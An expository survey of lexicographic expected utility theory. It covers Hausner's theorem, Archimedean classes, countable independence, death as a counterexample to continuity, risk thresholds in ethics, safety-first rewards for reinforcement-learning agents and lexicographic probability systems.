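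If there are n outcomes and the list needs K utilities, any lottery that gives every outcome some chance belongs to a flat, (n − 1 − K)-dimensional set of equally good lotteries. The graduate has three outcomes and two utilities, so no two lotteries are equally good. Bauch's axiom of Indifferent Points can replace continuity because it requires an (n − 2)-dimensional set of equally good lotteries, which means the list needs only one utility.

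Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes Hausner's proof as non-constructive. Fishburn gave a direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). It starts from preference intervals, each containing all the lotteries that lie between a worse one and a better one. All but one of Hausner's axioms are enough to sort these intervals into equivalence classes, which account for the hierarchy of utilities. Adding the remaining axiom makes the utilities linear and yields Hausner's theorem.

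Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof that continues Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's argument about improving arrows. Some hyperplane through the origin has every improving change either on it or on its positive side, and this hyperplane gives u₁. Under the Archimedean axiom, no improving change lies on the hyperplane. Without the axiom, some may, and they form a smaller cone, to which the same argument applies. The number of dimensions falls each time, so again there are at most n − 1 utilities.

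### The single-utility theorem as the one-entry case

With two classes of strict preference differences, the Archimedean axiom fails. Suppose that the step from y to x is infinitely larger than the step from t to s, and consider three mixtures:

- a = ½x + ½s
- b = ½y + ½s
- c = ½y + ½t

By independence, a ≻ b ≻ c. Moving from b to αa + (1−α)c gives a chance α/2 of getting x instead of y and a chance (1−α)/2 of getting t instead of s. The gain outweighs the loss for every positive α, so no mixture of a and c is worse than b.

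If there is only one class, the construction stops after the first utility, and that utility represents the preference by itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is therefore the special case of Hausner's theorem in which the list has one entry. Independence already makes the preference linear, and the Archimedean axiom limits the number of linear functions to one.

Nakamura generalises the axiom to longer lists. Given the order axioms and independence, a list of at most n utilities represents the preference exactly when no chain of n + 2 lotteries, each better than the next, has every step down infinitely larger than the following step. Such a chain would have n + 1 steps, each in a different class. When n is 1, the chain has three lotteries, and the condition is the half of the Archimedean axiom that requires some mixture of the best and worst to be worse than the middle one. The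 other half then follows from independence. Nakamura's condition refers only to preferences, whereas Fishburn had limited the length of the list by an axiom about the hierarchy of classes.

### What the lower utilities measure

Suppose that no utility on a list is superfluous. Another list of the same length then represents the same preference if and only if each of its utilities u′ₖ has the form

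u′ₖ = aₖuₖ + (any multiples of u₁, …, uₖ₋₁) + a constant, where aₖ is positive.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, write this as u′ = Au + b, where A is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. The transformation can add multiples of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one, but not the reverse.

For example, adding five times the graduate's first utility to the second changes the second utility of the research post from 0 to 5, and subtracting five times the first changes it to −5. Neither change affects any choice, because the graduate uses the second utility only to compare lotteries with equal chances of the research post, so the post contributes equally to both. But adding even 0.01 times the second utility to the first gives the teaching post a first utility of 0.01. The teaching post would then rank above a 0.5% chance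 of the research post, although the graduate prefers that chance.

The first utility has the same meaning as an ordinary expected utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but the ratios of its differences are the same on every scale. A lower utility is meaningful only for comparisons between lotteries tied on all the higher ones. Suppose a part-time teaching post is exactly as good for the graduate as a 60% chance of the full teaching post and a 40% chance of no post. All three outcomes have first utility 0, so on every scale for the lower utility, the difference between no post and the part-time post is 0.6 times the difference between no post and the full one.

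Steps between two research posts are also measurable, because both posts have first utility 1. Suppose one post is in Lisbon and the other in Oslo, and an even chance of Lisbon or no post is exactly as good as an even chance of Oslo or the teaching post. Lisbon's advantage over Oslo on the second scale then equals that of a teaching post over no post. But the step from no post to either research post has no definite size or sign on that scale. We therefore cannot determine from the preferences whether a research post is also better than a teaching post in whatever respect the second utility measures.

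An example by Nakamura shows that a lower-priority utility can be misleading when read by itself. Someone maximises expected money and, among lotteries with equal expectations, prefers the one with the smaller variance. The variance is the expected square of the payment minus the square of its expectation, so when the expectations are equal, a smaller variance means a smaller expected square. The utilities x and −x² for a payment of x, in that order, therefore represent this preference. By itself, −x² looks like the utility of someone who would rather not be paid at all. The function 1,000x − x² would work equally well as the second utility, and it looks like the utility of someone who wants more money only up to $500.

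### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may have no end and may even have no beginning. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each infinitely better than the one before, and every lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. Of two different lotteries, the person prefers the one that gives a higher probability to the highest-numbered outcome on which their probabilities differ. Such an outcome always exists because each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. But no utility comes first in the list, because for every outcome there is a higher-numbered one that matters more.

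Hausner and Wendel (1952), in *Ordered vector spaces*, supplied the mathematics for such cases. Each option has a real number for every member of some ordered set of places, instead of for each position in a numbered list. The places where this number is not zero must be well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. Any two different options therefore have a first place where they differ. Hausner and Wendel proved the result for vector spaces, and McCarthy and colleagues extended it to lotteries and all other convex sets.

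If no place in the list of utilities is superfluous, the places correspond one to one with the Archimedean classes, and any ordering of classes is possible. For example, if there is an outcome for each real number, and each outcome is infinitely better than all those with lower numbers, then there is one class for each real number and another class between any two. Only a finite set of outcomes guarantees a finite list, although Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite list for every set of outcomes. When the set is infinite, a finite list requires a further axiom, such as Fishburn's or Nakamura's. The person who considers expected money and then variance satisfies Nakamura's axiom with two utilities, although there are infinitely many possible payments.

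Chipman proved in 1960 that every complete and transitive preference on any set has a lexicographic representation if the entries need not be linear, so lexicographic comparison alone excludes no such preference. One such representation gives each option a list of zeros and ones, with one place for every option y. The entry at y is 1 if the option is at least as good as y, and 0 otherwise. A better option then has a 1 wherever a worse one does, and at least one more. If the places are well-ordered, there is a first place where the two lists differ, and the better option has the 1 there. Hausner's theorem adds the linearity of the entries, which comes from independence.

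### Incomplete preferences without continuity

McCarthy and colleagues drop completeness as well as the Archimedean axiom. They prove that a transitive and reflexive preference satisfies independence if and only if a family of lexicographic utilities, each a list of utilities rather than a single one, represents it by weak unanimity. This means that one option is weakly preferred to another exactly when every member of the family ranks it at least as high.

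The proof first shows that if p is not at least as good as q, the preference can be completed so that q is better than p, without violating independence or reversing any existing preference. The original preference therefore contains exactly the comparisons on which all such completions agree. By the general form of Hausner's theorem, each completion then has a lexicographic utility.

The theorem covers the earlier example of a preference involving uncountably many goods, which satisfied mixture continuity but which no set of real-valued utilities could represent. The person with that preference regarded a change d as an improvement when it came with 1/n² units of each of any n goods, but not by itself. A list of two utilities can assign (1, 0) to a unit of each good and (0, −1) to d. The n goods then add n × 1/n² = 1/n to the first utility, so d together with the goods is an improvement,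 while d alone is worse than no change.

In 1982, Fishburn proved a weaker result for finitely many outcomes. It provides a single list that places the better of any two ranked lotteries higher, but the list also ranks pairs that the person leaves unranked, so we cannot recover the preference from it. D. Borie obtained the full representation for finitely many outcomes in 2016.

The theorem assumes no continuity condition, so it avoids the conflict in which mixture continuity and a strengthened Archimedean axiom together force completeness. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that this conflict is a reason to distrust the intuitions behind both conditions, since the two seem to rest on much the same idea. The drawback of giving up both is that the class of representations becomes much larger. Even preferences that are incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as uncertainty about how much a teaching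 post is worth, can have completions in which one post matters infinitely more than another.

### Lotteries with countably many outcomes

Independence concerns mixtures of finitely many lotteries. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends it to countably many:

Suppose each lottery qᵢ is at least as good as the corresponding lottery pᵢ. Then the mixture that gives each qᵢ with probability αᵢ is at least as good as the mixture that gives each pᵢ with the same probability. If qᵢ is better than pᵢ for some i with αᵢ > 0, the first mixture is better.

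Russell defends this countable independence with an argument that Savage used for two events. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, and also if the Democrat won, should buy it without waiting for the result. The same reasoning seems to apply when there are countably many possibilities instead of two.

Russell proves that a complete and transitive preference satisfies countable independence exactly when it is represented by a lexicographic utility whose entries all lie between −1 and 1 and whose places are ordinals. Ordinals extend the counting numbers but remain well-ordered, so there is a most important utility and, after any initial run of utilities, a next one unless the list has ended. The list can be longer than any sequence numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

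The bounds rule out the St Petersburg lottery, which has utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities that halve each time. This lottery is better than every one of its outcomes, so by countable independence, replacing each outcome with the lottery itself would produce a better lottery. But a mixture in which every component is the St Petersburg lottery is just the St Petersburg lottery, so it would have to be better than itself. Savage's seventh axiom excluded unbounded utilities for much the same reason.

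Countable independence also rules out an infinite sequence of outcomes in which each is infinitely better than the one before. A lottery that gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is better than each of them, because for any outcome it gives some chance of the next. The same contradiction follows. The preference over numbered outcomes described above satisfies independence for finite lotteries, but no extension of it to countably infinite lotteries satisfies countable independence.

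Lexicographic utility allows an infinite sequence of outcomes in which each is infinitely better than the next. For example, let the nth outcome have utility 1 in the nth place and 0 elsewhere. A lottery that gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has utility (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), so it is worse than the first outcome and better than the second.

Given the Archimedean axiom, preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when the expectation of a single bounded utility function represents them. Without the axiom, preferences may contain infinite differences, but the utilities at each level must still be bounded. Russell concludes that the difficulties of unbounded utilities are separate from those of infinite utilities. On his account, giving up the Archimedean axiom does not solve the St Petersburg problem, because countable independence excludes that lottery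 with or without the axiom. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover had suggested that giving it up might help. Countable independence also does not solve the problem of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, outweighs every finite consideration.

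## An outcome that no gain can offset: death, disaster and safety-first rewards

Death is the usual counterexample to the Archimedean axiom. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, recount a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death. The axiom implies that they should also prefer 5 cents with some small enough chance of death to 2 cents for certain. Arrow conceded that this seems "outrageous at first blush", but accepted it.

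### A few cents against a life

If a gain is worth g and a loss has size L on the same utility scale, a risk p of the loss is worth taking when (1−p)g exceeds pL, or when p is below the break-even risk g/(g + L). Chanel and Chichilnisky set L at $5.5 million, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the value of preventing one death. Economists derive such figures largely from the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous work, so they do not imply that anyone would sell their life for that sum. The break-even risk for an extra 3 cents is then about 5.5 in a billion, or one in 183 million. If death were a million times worse, the break-even risk would be one in 183 trillion, and it stays above zero for any finite loss.

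The standard reply to the objection is that people take such risks all the time, as when they cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain or don't bother to fasten a seat belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) that this reply misses the point. It may be reasonable to take a tiny risk of death for a small gain, but the axiom also implies that it is unreasonable to refuse every such risk, however tiny.

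Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take another reply more seriously, which is that someone who refuses a million offers of a dollar, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, gives up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. But this answer helps only a person who would accept all the offers as a package, and someone for whom death is infinitely worse than any loss of money would refuse the package too.

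### From one dollar less to nothing at all

Many people would reject the axiom only where the possible loss is huge. In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin argued that this position is hard to maintain. He considered a series of annual incomes that falls from over $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. A small risk of losing a dollar seems worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one. But no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of losing a high income altogether. Temkin argued that the first judgement, applied at every step of the series, contradicts the second if "at least as good as" is transitive and equally good prizes can replace each other in lotteries. He had criticised transitivity for years, and the argument seemed to give another reason to reject it.

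Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof is circular, because it gives every lottery a real-valued expected utility, which by itself guarantees continuity in all cases. They supplied a better proof. Take five incomes a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e and suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each of the middle three is exactly as good as a 50–50 lottery between its two neighbours.

1. Income d is as good as an even chance of c or e.
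2. Income c is as good as an even chance of b or d. Replacing d with the lottery from step 1 gives a 50% chance of b, a 25% chance of c and a 25% chance of e.
3. Income b is as good as an even chance of a or c. Replacing c with the lottery from step 2 gives a 50% chance of a, a 25% chance of b, a 12.5% chance of c and a 12.5% chance of e.

Someone with income b is therefore indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble that has a one-in-eight chance of the worst income and can raise their income to a at most. Other probabilities or a longer series would change the risk, but it would never be zero.

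This is not quite the Archimedean axiom, because the final lottery still includes b and c, but in 2012 the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen showed that full continuity follows if independence also holds. The reason lies in the Archimedean classes of the previous section. If continuity holds for neighbouring incomes, each one-dollar step is finitely comparable with the next, so all the steps belong to one class. The fall from the top to the bottom consists of finitely many steps, so it is only finitely larger than any one of them. In the example, b is exactly as good as a 75% chance of a and a 25% chance of e. If every dollar mattered equally, a person with $1,000,000 a year would accept one more dollar even if it came with a risk of about one in a million of having nothing. The acceptable risk is smaller if dollars matter more to the poor.

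Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up the transitivity of indifference as a desperate measure, and consider three alternatives. The first is to deny that small steps can lead from comfort to disaster, on the grounds that at some step the value drops infinitely or a more important good is lost. But no particular dollar of income seems to make an infinite difference.

The second is to deny that equally good prizes are interchangeable. Examples like Allais's give some reason to do so. A cautious person might find $1,000 for certain as good as a 90% chance of $3,000, yet prefer the chance of $3,000 when a coin must land heads before they get either. But such examples depend on a large gap between the prizes, and a longer version of the proof replaces each income only with a lottery over neighbouring incomes.

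Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also derive the conclusion without any replacement. They assume that continuity holds for small differences between lotteries as well as between incomes, and that anything as good as a slightly worse option is also slightly worse. The lottery over c and e is as good as d, so it is slightly worse than c. Income c is then as good as some lottery over b and that lottery, and so on up the series.

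Arrhenius and Rabinowicz favour the third way out, rejecting continuity for some small steps. At some point in the series, incomes stop being satisfactory. A person who is sure of a satisfactory life might reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a slight improvement, even if the two lives differ by only a dollar a year. If the borderline is vague, no step is clearly the exception, so continuity seems to hold at each. They compare this to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

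This solution is hard to accept for anyone who also accepts independence. Suppose that $30,000 is the lowest satisfactory income and the only borderline in the series. The step from $30,000 to $29,999 is then infinitely larger than each step above it, and so than all of them together. A person with $30,000 would have to refuse a gamble that pays $1 million with a probability of 99.9999% and $29,999 otherwise. The intuition about disaster was that a dollar isn't worth the risk of ruin, but this person must turn down a near-certain $1 million to avoid a tiny risk of losing one dollar.

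### Any difference in risk decides

A person who puts avoiding death before everything else chooses whichever option gives the lowest probability of death. That isn't always staying at home, which is also risky. If one side of the street is safer by one part in a trillion, they walk there, no matter how much time, money or company they give up. Their other preferences matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens because nearly everything a person does affects their chance of dying at least slightly.

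*VNM expected utility theory*, a post on an internet forum, makes the same point about someone who prefers green socks to red but cares infinitely more about living forever. If they cannot tell which socks make immortality more likely, they should "keep thinking" rather than pick the green ones. Their preference for green, the second utility, decides only when time runs out, as when two auctions for socks are about to close. The post concludes that a person with lexicographic utilities will nearly always act like someone with the first utility alone. This is uncomfortable for defenders of lexicographic preferences, because most of what people care about then has almost no influence on what they do.

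The same difficulty affects public policy. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses lexicographic utilities to formulate the precautionary principle for threats such as catastrophic climate change. But if every available policy leaves some chance of catastrophe, and policies are ranked first by that chance, costs matter only when two policies leave exactly the same chance.

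In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) turns this into a general argument against moral theories on which some reasons always outweigh others, such as the view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it would do. A court can never be certain of guilt, so such a theory needs a limit on the acceptable risk of punishing the innocent. If no risk is acceptable, nobody may be punished, and if every risk short of certainty is acceptable, the prohibition almost never applies.

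The same choice arises in theories that require promoting a supreme good. Suppose that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Almost anyone with training and money would have some chance of producing a masterpiece. If any such chance takes priority over poverty relief, all charitable money should go to art. If only a guaranteed masterpiece takes priority, the supreme value of art never affects a donation.

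### Thresholds and slack

The obvious compromise is to allow a risk to be outweighed only if it is below some threshold. Huemer objects that two acts can each carry a risk just below the threshold while their combined risk is above it. Each act is then permissible whether or not one does the other, but doing both is forbidden.

The reply that the second act becomes wrong once the first has been done causes problems when applied to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person still exceeds the threshold, so the whole system would be forbidden. If each juror instead counts only the trials they have taken part in, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury.

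Huemer also considers applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. With a threshold of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But if ten cities each have a million innocent inhabitants, the soldier may launch a missile at one of them picked at random, because no inhabitant's risk exceeds 10%.

The axioms of expected utility help to locate the problem. Here are three options:

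| Option | Added risk of death | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | 0.8 in a million | $100 |
| C | 1.6 in a million | $200 |

Under a threshold of one in a million, risks up to that level don't count and larger ones rule an option out. B is then better than A, and A is better than C. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. Mixing B half and half with C gives a risk of 1.2 in a million, which is too high, while mixing A half and half with C gives 0.8 in a million, which is acceptable. So the mixture with B is worse than the mixture with A, even though B is better than A. The threshold also violates mixture continuity. A mixture of A and C with a risk of exactly one in a million is better than A, but any mixture with a slightly higher risk is worse.

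Slack, by contrast, ignores small differences in risk, whatever the total risk. With a slack of one in a million, B is better than A and C is better than B, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.8 in a million and the options are therefore ranked by gain. But C's risk exceeds A's by 1.6 in a million, so A is better than C, and the preference is not transitive.

Measuring slack from the safest available option avoids the cycle, but the person then chooses B from all three options and C when only B and C are available. Removing A, which they did not want, changes their choice between the other two, so no single ranking explains their choices. Some algorithms still use slack for practical reasons. Shakerinava and colleagues cite one by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib for decisions with several ranked objectives. It provably converges to a solution if each objective has some slack.

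No other repair can avoid such drawbacks. As the probability triangle showed, if a preference satisfies the order axioms and independence, and no chance of a gain ever makes up for a risk of disaster, then the preference ranks acts first by their exact probability of disaster. Huemer would instead give up the priority of avoiding disaster. If a disaster that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, a disaster with probability p counts with weight pW. A person who follows this rule chooses B over A if W is below $125 million.

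*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends priorities against this critique and argues that theories that include them can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. It helps their case that a priority among outcomes that are certain leaves the ranking of lotteries open, as the two filmgoers in the first section showed. For example, suppose a life is worth 1,000 and the total value of small pleasures approaches 1 as their number grows but never reaches it. No number of pleasures then outweighs a certain death, but enough of them outweigh any risk of death below a threshold just under one in a thousand.

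This is an ordinary expected utility in which death is only finitely bad, so it satisfies all the axioms, including the Archimedean one. It also avoids Huemer's problem of two permissible acts. If each act is best whether or not one does the other, then doing both has the highest expected utility. Once the first act has provided enough pleasures, more of them add almost nothing, so a second risk is no longer worth taking. The drawback is that the value of one person's pleasure depends on how many other people have theirs.

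### Safety-first rewards

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Shakerinava and colleagues examine how this changes when one outcome is so bad that avoiding it takes priority, as when an AI system must above all stay inside a restricted test environment.

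Call that outcome d, and call every outcome that is not exactly as bad as d safe. Their axiom, Safety First, reads:

For all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every ε > 0, the lottery εd + (1−ε)p is worse than q.

The axiom is stronger than Arrow's example requires, because even if q is the worst safe outcome and p the best, no risk of d is worth taking to exchange q for p. It violates continuity whenever one safe lottery p is better than another safe lottery q. The mixture αp + (1−α)d is worse than q for every α below 1 and better than q when α is 1, so no mixture of p and d is exactly as good as q. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore assume continuity only among safe lotteries, but keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries.

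As in the probability triangle, independence then implies that the agent ranks lotteries first by their probability of d. If two lotteries have the same probability of d, the agent ranks them by their safe parts.

Hausner's theorem implies that some list of utilities represents such a preference, and here two are enough. A safe outcome has utilities (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and d has utilities (−1, 0). The first utility of a lottery is then minus the probability of disaster. For example, a lottery with a one-third chance of d, a one-half chance of a safe outcome worth 8 and a one-sixth chance of a safe outcome worth 4 has utilities (−1/3, 14/3).

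#### The recursion for sequences

An agent's outcome is a whole sequence of events. To give each event its own reward, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. For each event e, either putting e in front of two futures never changes which of them is better, or e makes all futures equally good. An event of the second kind is terminal, since nothing after it matters. The utilities of a sequence that begins with e and continues with a future τ are then:

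- (−1, 0) if e is a disaster.
- (0, r(e)) if e is terminal but safe.
- (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)) otherwise.

Here r(e) is the reward for e, and γ(e) is a positive multiplier that discounts later rewards. Since u₁(τ) is minus the probability of a later disaster, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that no disaster follows. The reward for e is weighted by this probability.

Suppose an event has reward 5 and multiplier 0.9, and is followed by a 90% chance of a safe ending worth 10 and a 10% chance of disaster. The future has utilities (−0.1, 9), so the whole has utilities (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 9), or (−0.1, 12.6). This is correct because the safe sequence is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and has a probability of 90%, and 0.9 × 14 = 12.6.

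The first entry has no discount, so a disaster in the distant future is as bad as one now. All disasters are also equally bad, and an agent that has already caused one has no reason to avoid causing another. Ranking disasters by size would require further utilities and a weaker axiom than Safety First.

#### Priorities, constraints and penalties

A common alternative is to maximise reward subject to a limit on risk, which gives a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the limit is 1%, and an agent can choose between a safe action with reward 0 and an action with reward 10 and a 2% risk of disaster. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin, for an expected reward of 5 and a risk of exactly 1%. The mixture is better than either action alone, which violates independence. The best action may also depend on where the agent might have started. If it starts half the time in a different state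 with no risk, it can take the risky action every time it faces this choice, because the average risk is still 1%. Constrained problems violate continuity as well as independence.

A lexicographic agent always takes the safe action here and never needs to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem where every utility on the list is discounted, some fixed rule assigning one action to each state is optimal from every starting state, as in ordinary Markov decision processes. They conclude that these properties of optimal policies do not depend on continuity. But the theorem as stated does not cover the safety-first reward, whose first entry is undiscounted. This makes little difference for tasks with a fixed number of steps, because one can work backwards from the last step and choose the lexicographically best action at each, provided the state includes the number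 of steps left.

A third approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every unit of risk. In the same example, this agent takes the risky action if the penalty for a certain disaster is below 500. Shakerinava and colleagues compare all three approaches for an agent that must reach a target on the far side of a dangerous region. The lexicographic agent goes round the region, while the agent with a penalty cuts through part of it because that path is shorter. An agent with a limit on risk takes the first path if the limit is zero and the second if the limit is high enough. When no path is completely safe, a limit of zero rules out every path, but the lexicographic agent can still choose the safest one.

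Exact ties remain a problem. In another of their examples, an agent in one state gives up a large reward for a lower chance of disaster. In another state, both directions are equally dangerous, so the agent chooses by reward. This tie is exact because the example specifies the probabilities, but an agent that estimates them from experience will rarely find an exact tie. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

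### What choices can reveal

No finite number of choices can refute the Archimedean axiom. Someone who refuses an extra dollar at a one-in-a-million risk of death, and again at one in a billion and one in a trillion, might still accept it at one in a quadrillion. The axiom requires only that they accept the dollar at some risk above zero, and however many risks they refuse, there are smaller ones left to try. Galaabaatar and colleagues therefore describe the Archimedean property and mixture continuity as "empirically non-falsifiable in principle".

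For any three particular outcomes, a person can confirm the axiom with two choices, by taking one risk and refusing another. But the axiom covers every ranked triple, and there are usually infinitely many. Narens (1974) says in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* that such axioms, in measurement generally, cannot be verified empirically except in the most trivial cases.

Safety First, by contrast, is easy to refute. It fails if someone even once chooses a slightly more dangerous option for some other gain, as people seem to do when they cross a busy street for a bargain. Behaviour can therefore count against the view that death is infinitely bad, but can never conclusively support it.

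Mononen's result about weaker forms of independence showed that continuity can be tested alongside other assumptions. In a paper on cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people misweight probabilities, Mononen considers someone who ignores the outcomes two lotteries share when both have the same probability tree. If this person's preferences are also topologically continuous, they must maximise expected utility. So if their choices don't fit any expected utility, their preferences are not topologically continuous. The test works only if they do ignore shared outcomes, and it concerns a stronger condition than the Archimedean axiom.

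Two experiments by Chanel and Chichilnisky appear to show violations. In 1998 they asked 64 members of a French economics research centre whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills for €152,450, knowing that one of the pills was lethal. If a life is valued at $5.5 million, the risk is valued at about half a cent, yet 33 people refused. If every extra euro is worth the same to them, those 33 valued their own lives at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. In the 2009 experiment, 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no, and nine of the 15 had had children in the meantime. One person who switched to yes explained that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for less.

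The questions were hypothetical and offered only one level of risk. Someone who refuses one chance in a billion may accept one in a trillion, so the refusals are consistent with the axiom. They are harder to reconcile with the risks the same people presumably take on the road. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that those who refused may have focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability. The theory they propose adds a separate term for extreme outcomes to expected utility, and so gives up monotone continuity, the condition that as an event shrinks towards impossibility, changing what happens in it eventually stops mattering, however bad the change. But they hold that a probability of death can be low enough to accept, depending on the other outcomes, so their theory need not give death lexicographic priority.

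The other experiment, which Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) describe in *The influence of fear in decisions*, varied the probability. Fifty students imagined being kidnapped and locked up alone for different lengths of time. The researchers first measured how bad each student found periods of moderate length and how each weighted probabilities. They then asked what probability of 40 years' captivity, with three months otherwise, would be as bad as a guaranteed period in between. For 52% of the students, the answers fitted expected utility until the 40-year period was introduced, but not afterwards. Chanel and Chichilnisky attribute the change to fear. But any answer strictly between zero and one gives a finite rate at which the student would trade the catastrophe against a shorter captivity. It therefore satisfies the Archimedean condition for those three outcomes, even if it is far from what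 the student's earlier answers predicted.

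## Lexicographic probabilities: beliefs about events that are infinitely unlikely but possible

Infinite differences can occur in a person's beliefs as well as in their values. Someone may value every prize on an ordinary real-valued scale, yet consider one event infinitely less likely than another without considering it impossible. A single real-valued probability can't express this, because the less likely event's probability would have to be zero, and the event then would not affect expected utility.

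### What probability zero hides

Suppose a coin can land flat or on its edge, and a person gives these two states probabilities 1 and 0. Ticket A pays $1 either way, and ticket B pays $1 only if the coin lands flat. The tickets have the same expected utility, so the person is indifferent and might choose B. But A weakly dominates B, because it never pays less and pays more if the coin lands on its edge. Maximizing expected utility can therefore violate admissibility, the requirement never to choose a weakly dominated option.

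Conditional probability given that the coin lands on its edge is also undefined, because it is zero divided by zero for any event. The person's preferences don't determine it either. As with called-off gambles, the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only if the coin lands on its edge, such as winning $100 in that case and winning nothing.

Both problems disappear if every state has a positive probability, but that requirement is too strong for some purposes. Under it, the person must let a large enough prize on the edge outweigh a small one on the flat. It would also rule out many solutions in game theory. Hyogo (2009), in *A Survey on Axiomatic Development of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, points out that it excludes equilibria in which nobody randomises, because each player is then certain what the others will do and gives anything else they could do probability zero.

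### A list of probabilities

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) keeps the zero probabilities but adds further probability distributions to break ties. A lexicographic probability system is a list p₁, …, p_K of probability distributions over finitely many states. The person has one real-valued utility function and compares acts by their expected utility under p₁, using p₂ to break ties, and so on. Suppose p₁ makes it certain that the coin lands flat and p₂ makes it certain that it lands on its edge. Ticket A then has expected utilities (1, 1) and ticket B has (1, 0). The tickets tie under p₁, but A has the higher expected utility under p₂, so the person prefers A.

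A die gives an example with a longer list. Let p₁ give each of the six faces probability 1/6, let p₂ give each of the 12 edges probability 1/12, and let p₃ give each of the eight corners probability 1/8. Landing on an edge is then infinitely less likely than landing on a face, and landing on a corner is infinitely less likely still. Suppose utility equals money, and compare a bet that pays v dollars on face 1 with a bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge. The person prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets have the same expectation under p₁, but the second has a higher expectation under p₂, so the person prefers it and no value of v makes the two bets equally good.

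### Continuity within a single state

The acts in this model are Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries. Blume and colleagues keep four of the axioms for them: order, independence (for indifference too), nontriviality (some act is better than another) and state independence (preferences between lotteries are the same given any state that makes a difference to the person). They replace the Archimedean axiom, which applied to all acts, with a conditional Archimedean axiom:

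For every state s, if x ≻ y ≻ z given s, then some mixture of x and z is better than y given s, and another is worse.

Here a person prefers x to y given s if they prefer x to y when both acts are changed to yield the same lotteries in every state other than s. The restricted axiom still excludes infinitely bad prizes. Someone who won't accept any risk of execution to get $2 instead of $1 violates it, because all three prizes can occur in the same state. But the axiom allows infinite differences in likelihood between states. The person with the coin prefers $1 if it lands flat to $1 if it lands on its edge, and prefers either to nothing. They also prefer any positive chance of $1 if it lands flat to $1 if it lands on its edge. This violates the full Archimedean axiom but not the conditional one, because the acts differ in more than one state.

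Blume and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if a utility function and a lexicographic probability system (an ordered list of probability distributions) represent it. They also prove that the list never needs more distributions than there are states.

1. Find the utility function. Given any one state, the preference satisfies all the axioms of the expected utility theorem, so an expected utility represents it. By state independence, the same function u works for every state that makes a difference.
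2. Turn acts into lists of numbers. Replace the lottery in each state by its utility. The preference now ranks lists of real numbers, with one entry per state, and still satisfies order and independence.
3. Apply Hausner's theorem. It yields linear functions U₁, …, U_K that rank these lists lexicographically. Apart from a constant, each function is a weighted sum of the entries.
4. Turn the weights into probabilities. Raising the utility in one state never makes an act worse, so the first function to give a state a non-zero weight gives it a positive one. U₁ therefore has no negative weights. A later function can have negative weights only on states that already have a positive weight in an earlier one. Adding large enough multiples of the earlier functions removes them without changing any comparison. Dividing the weights of each function by their sum gives p₁, …, p_K.

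The person with the set of desirable gambles D₂ thought a coin was fair and broke ties in favour of heads. They rank gambles (a, b) first by a + b and then, say, by a − b. Adding a + b to a − b gives 2a, which has no negative weight. So p₁ gives heads and tails equal probability, and p₂ gives heads probability 1.

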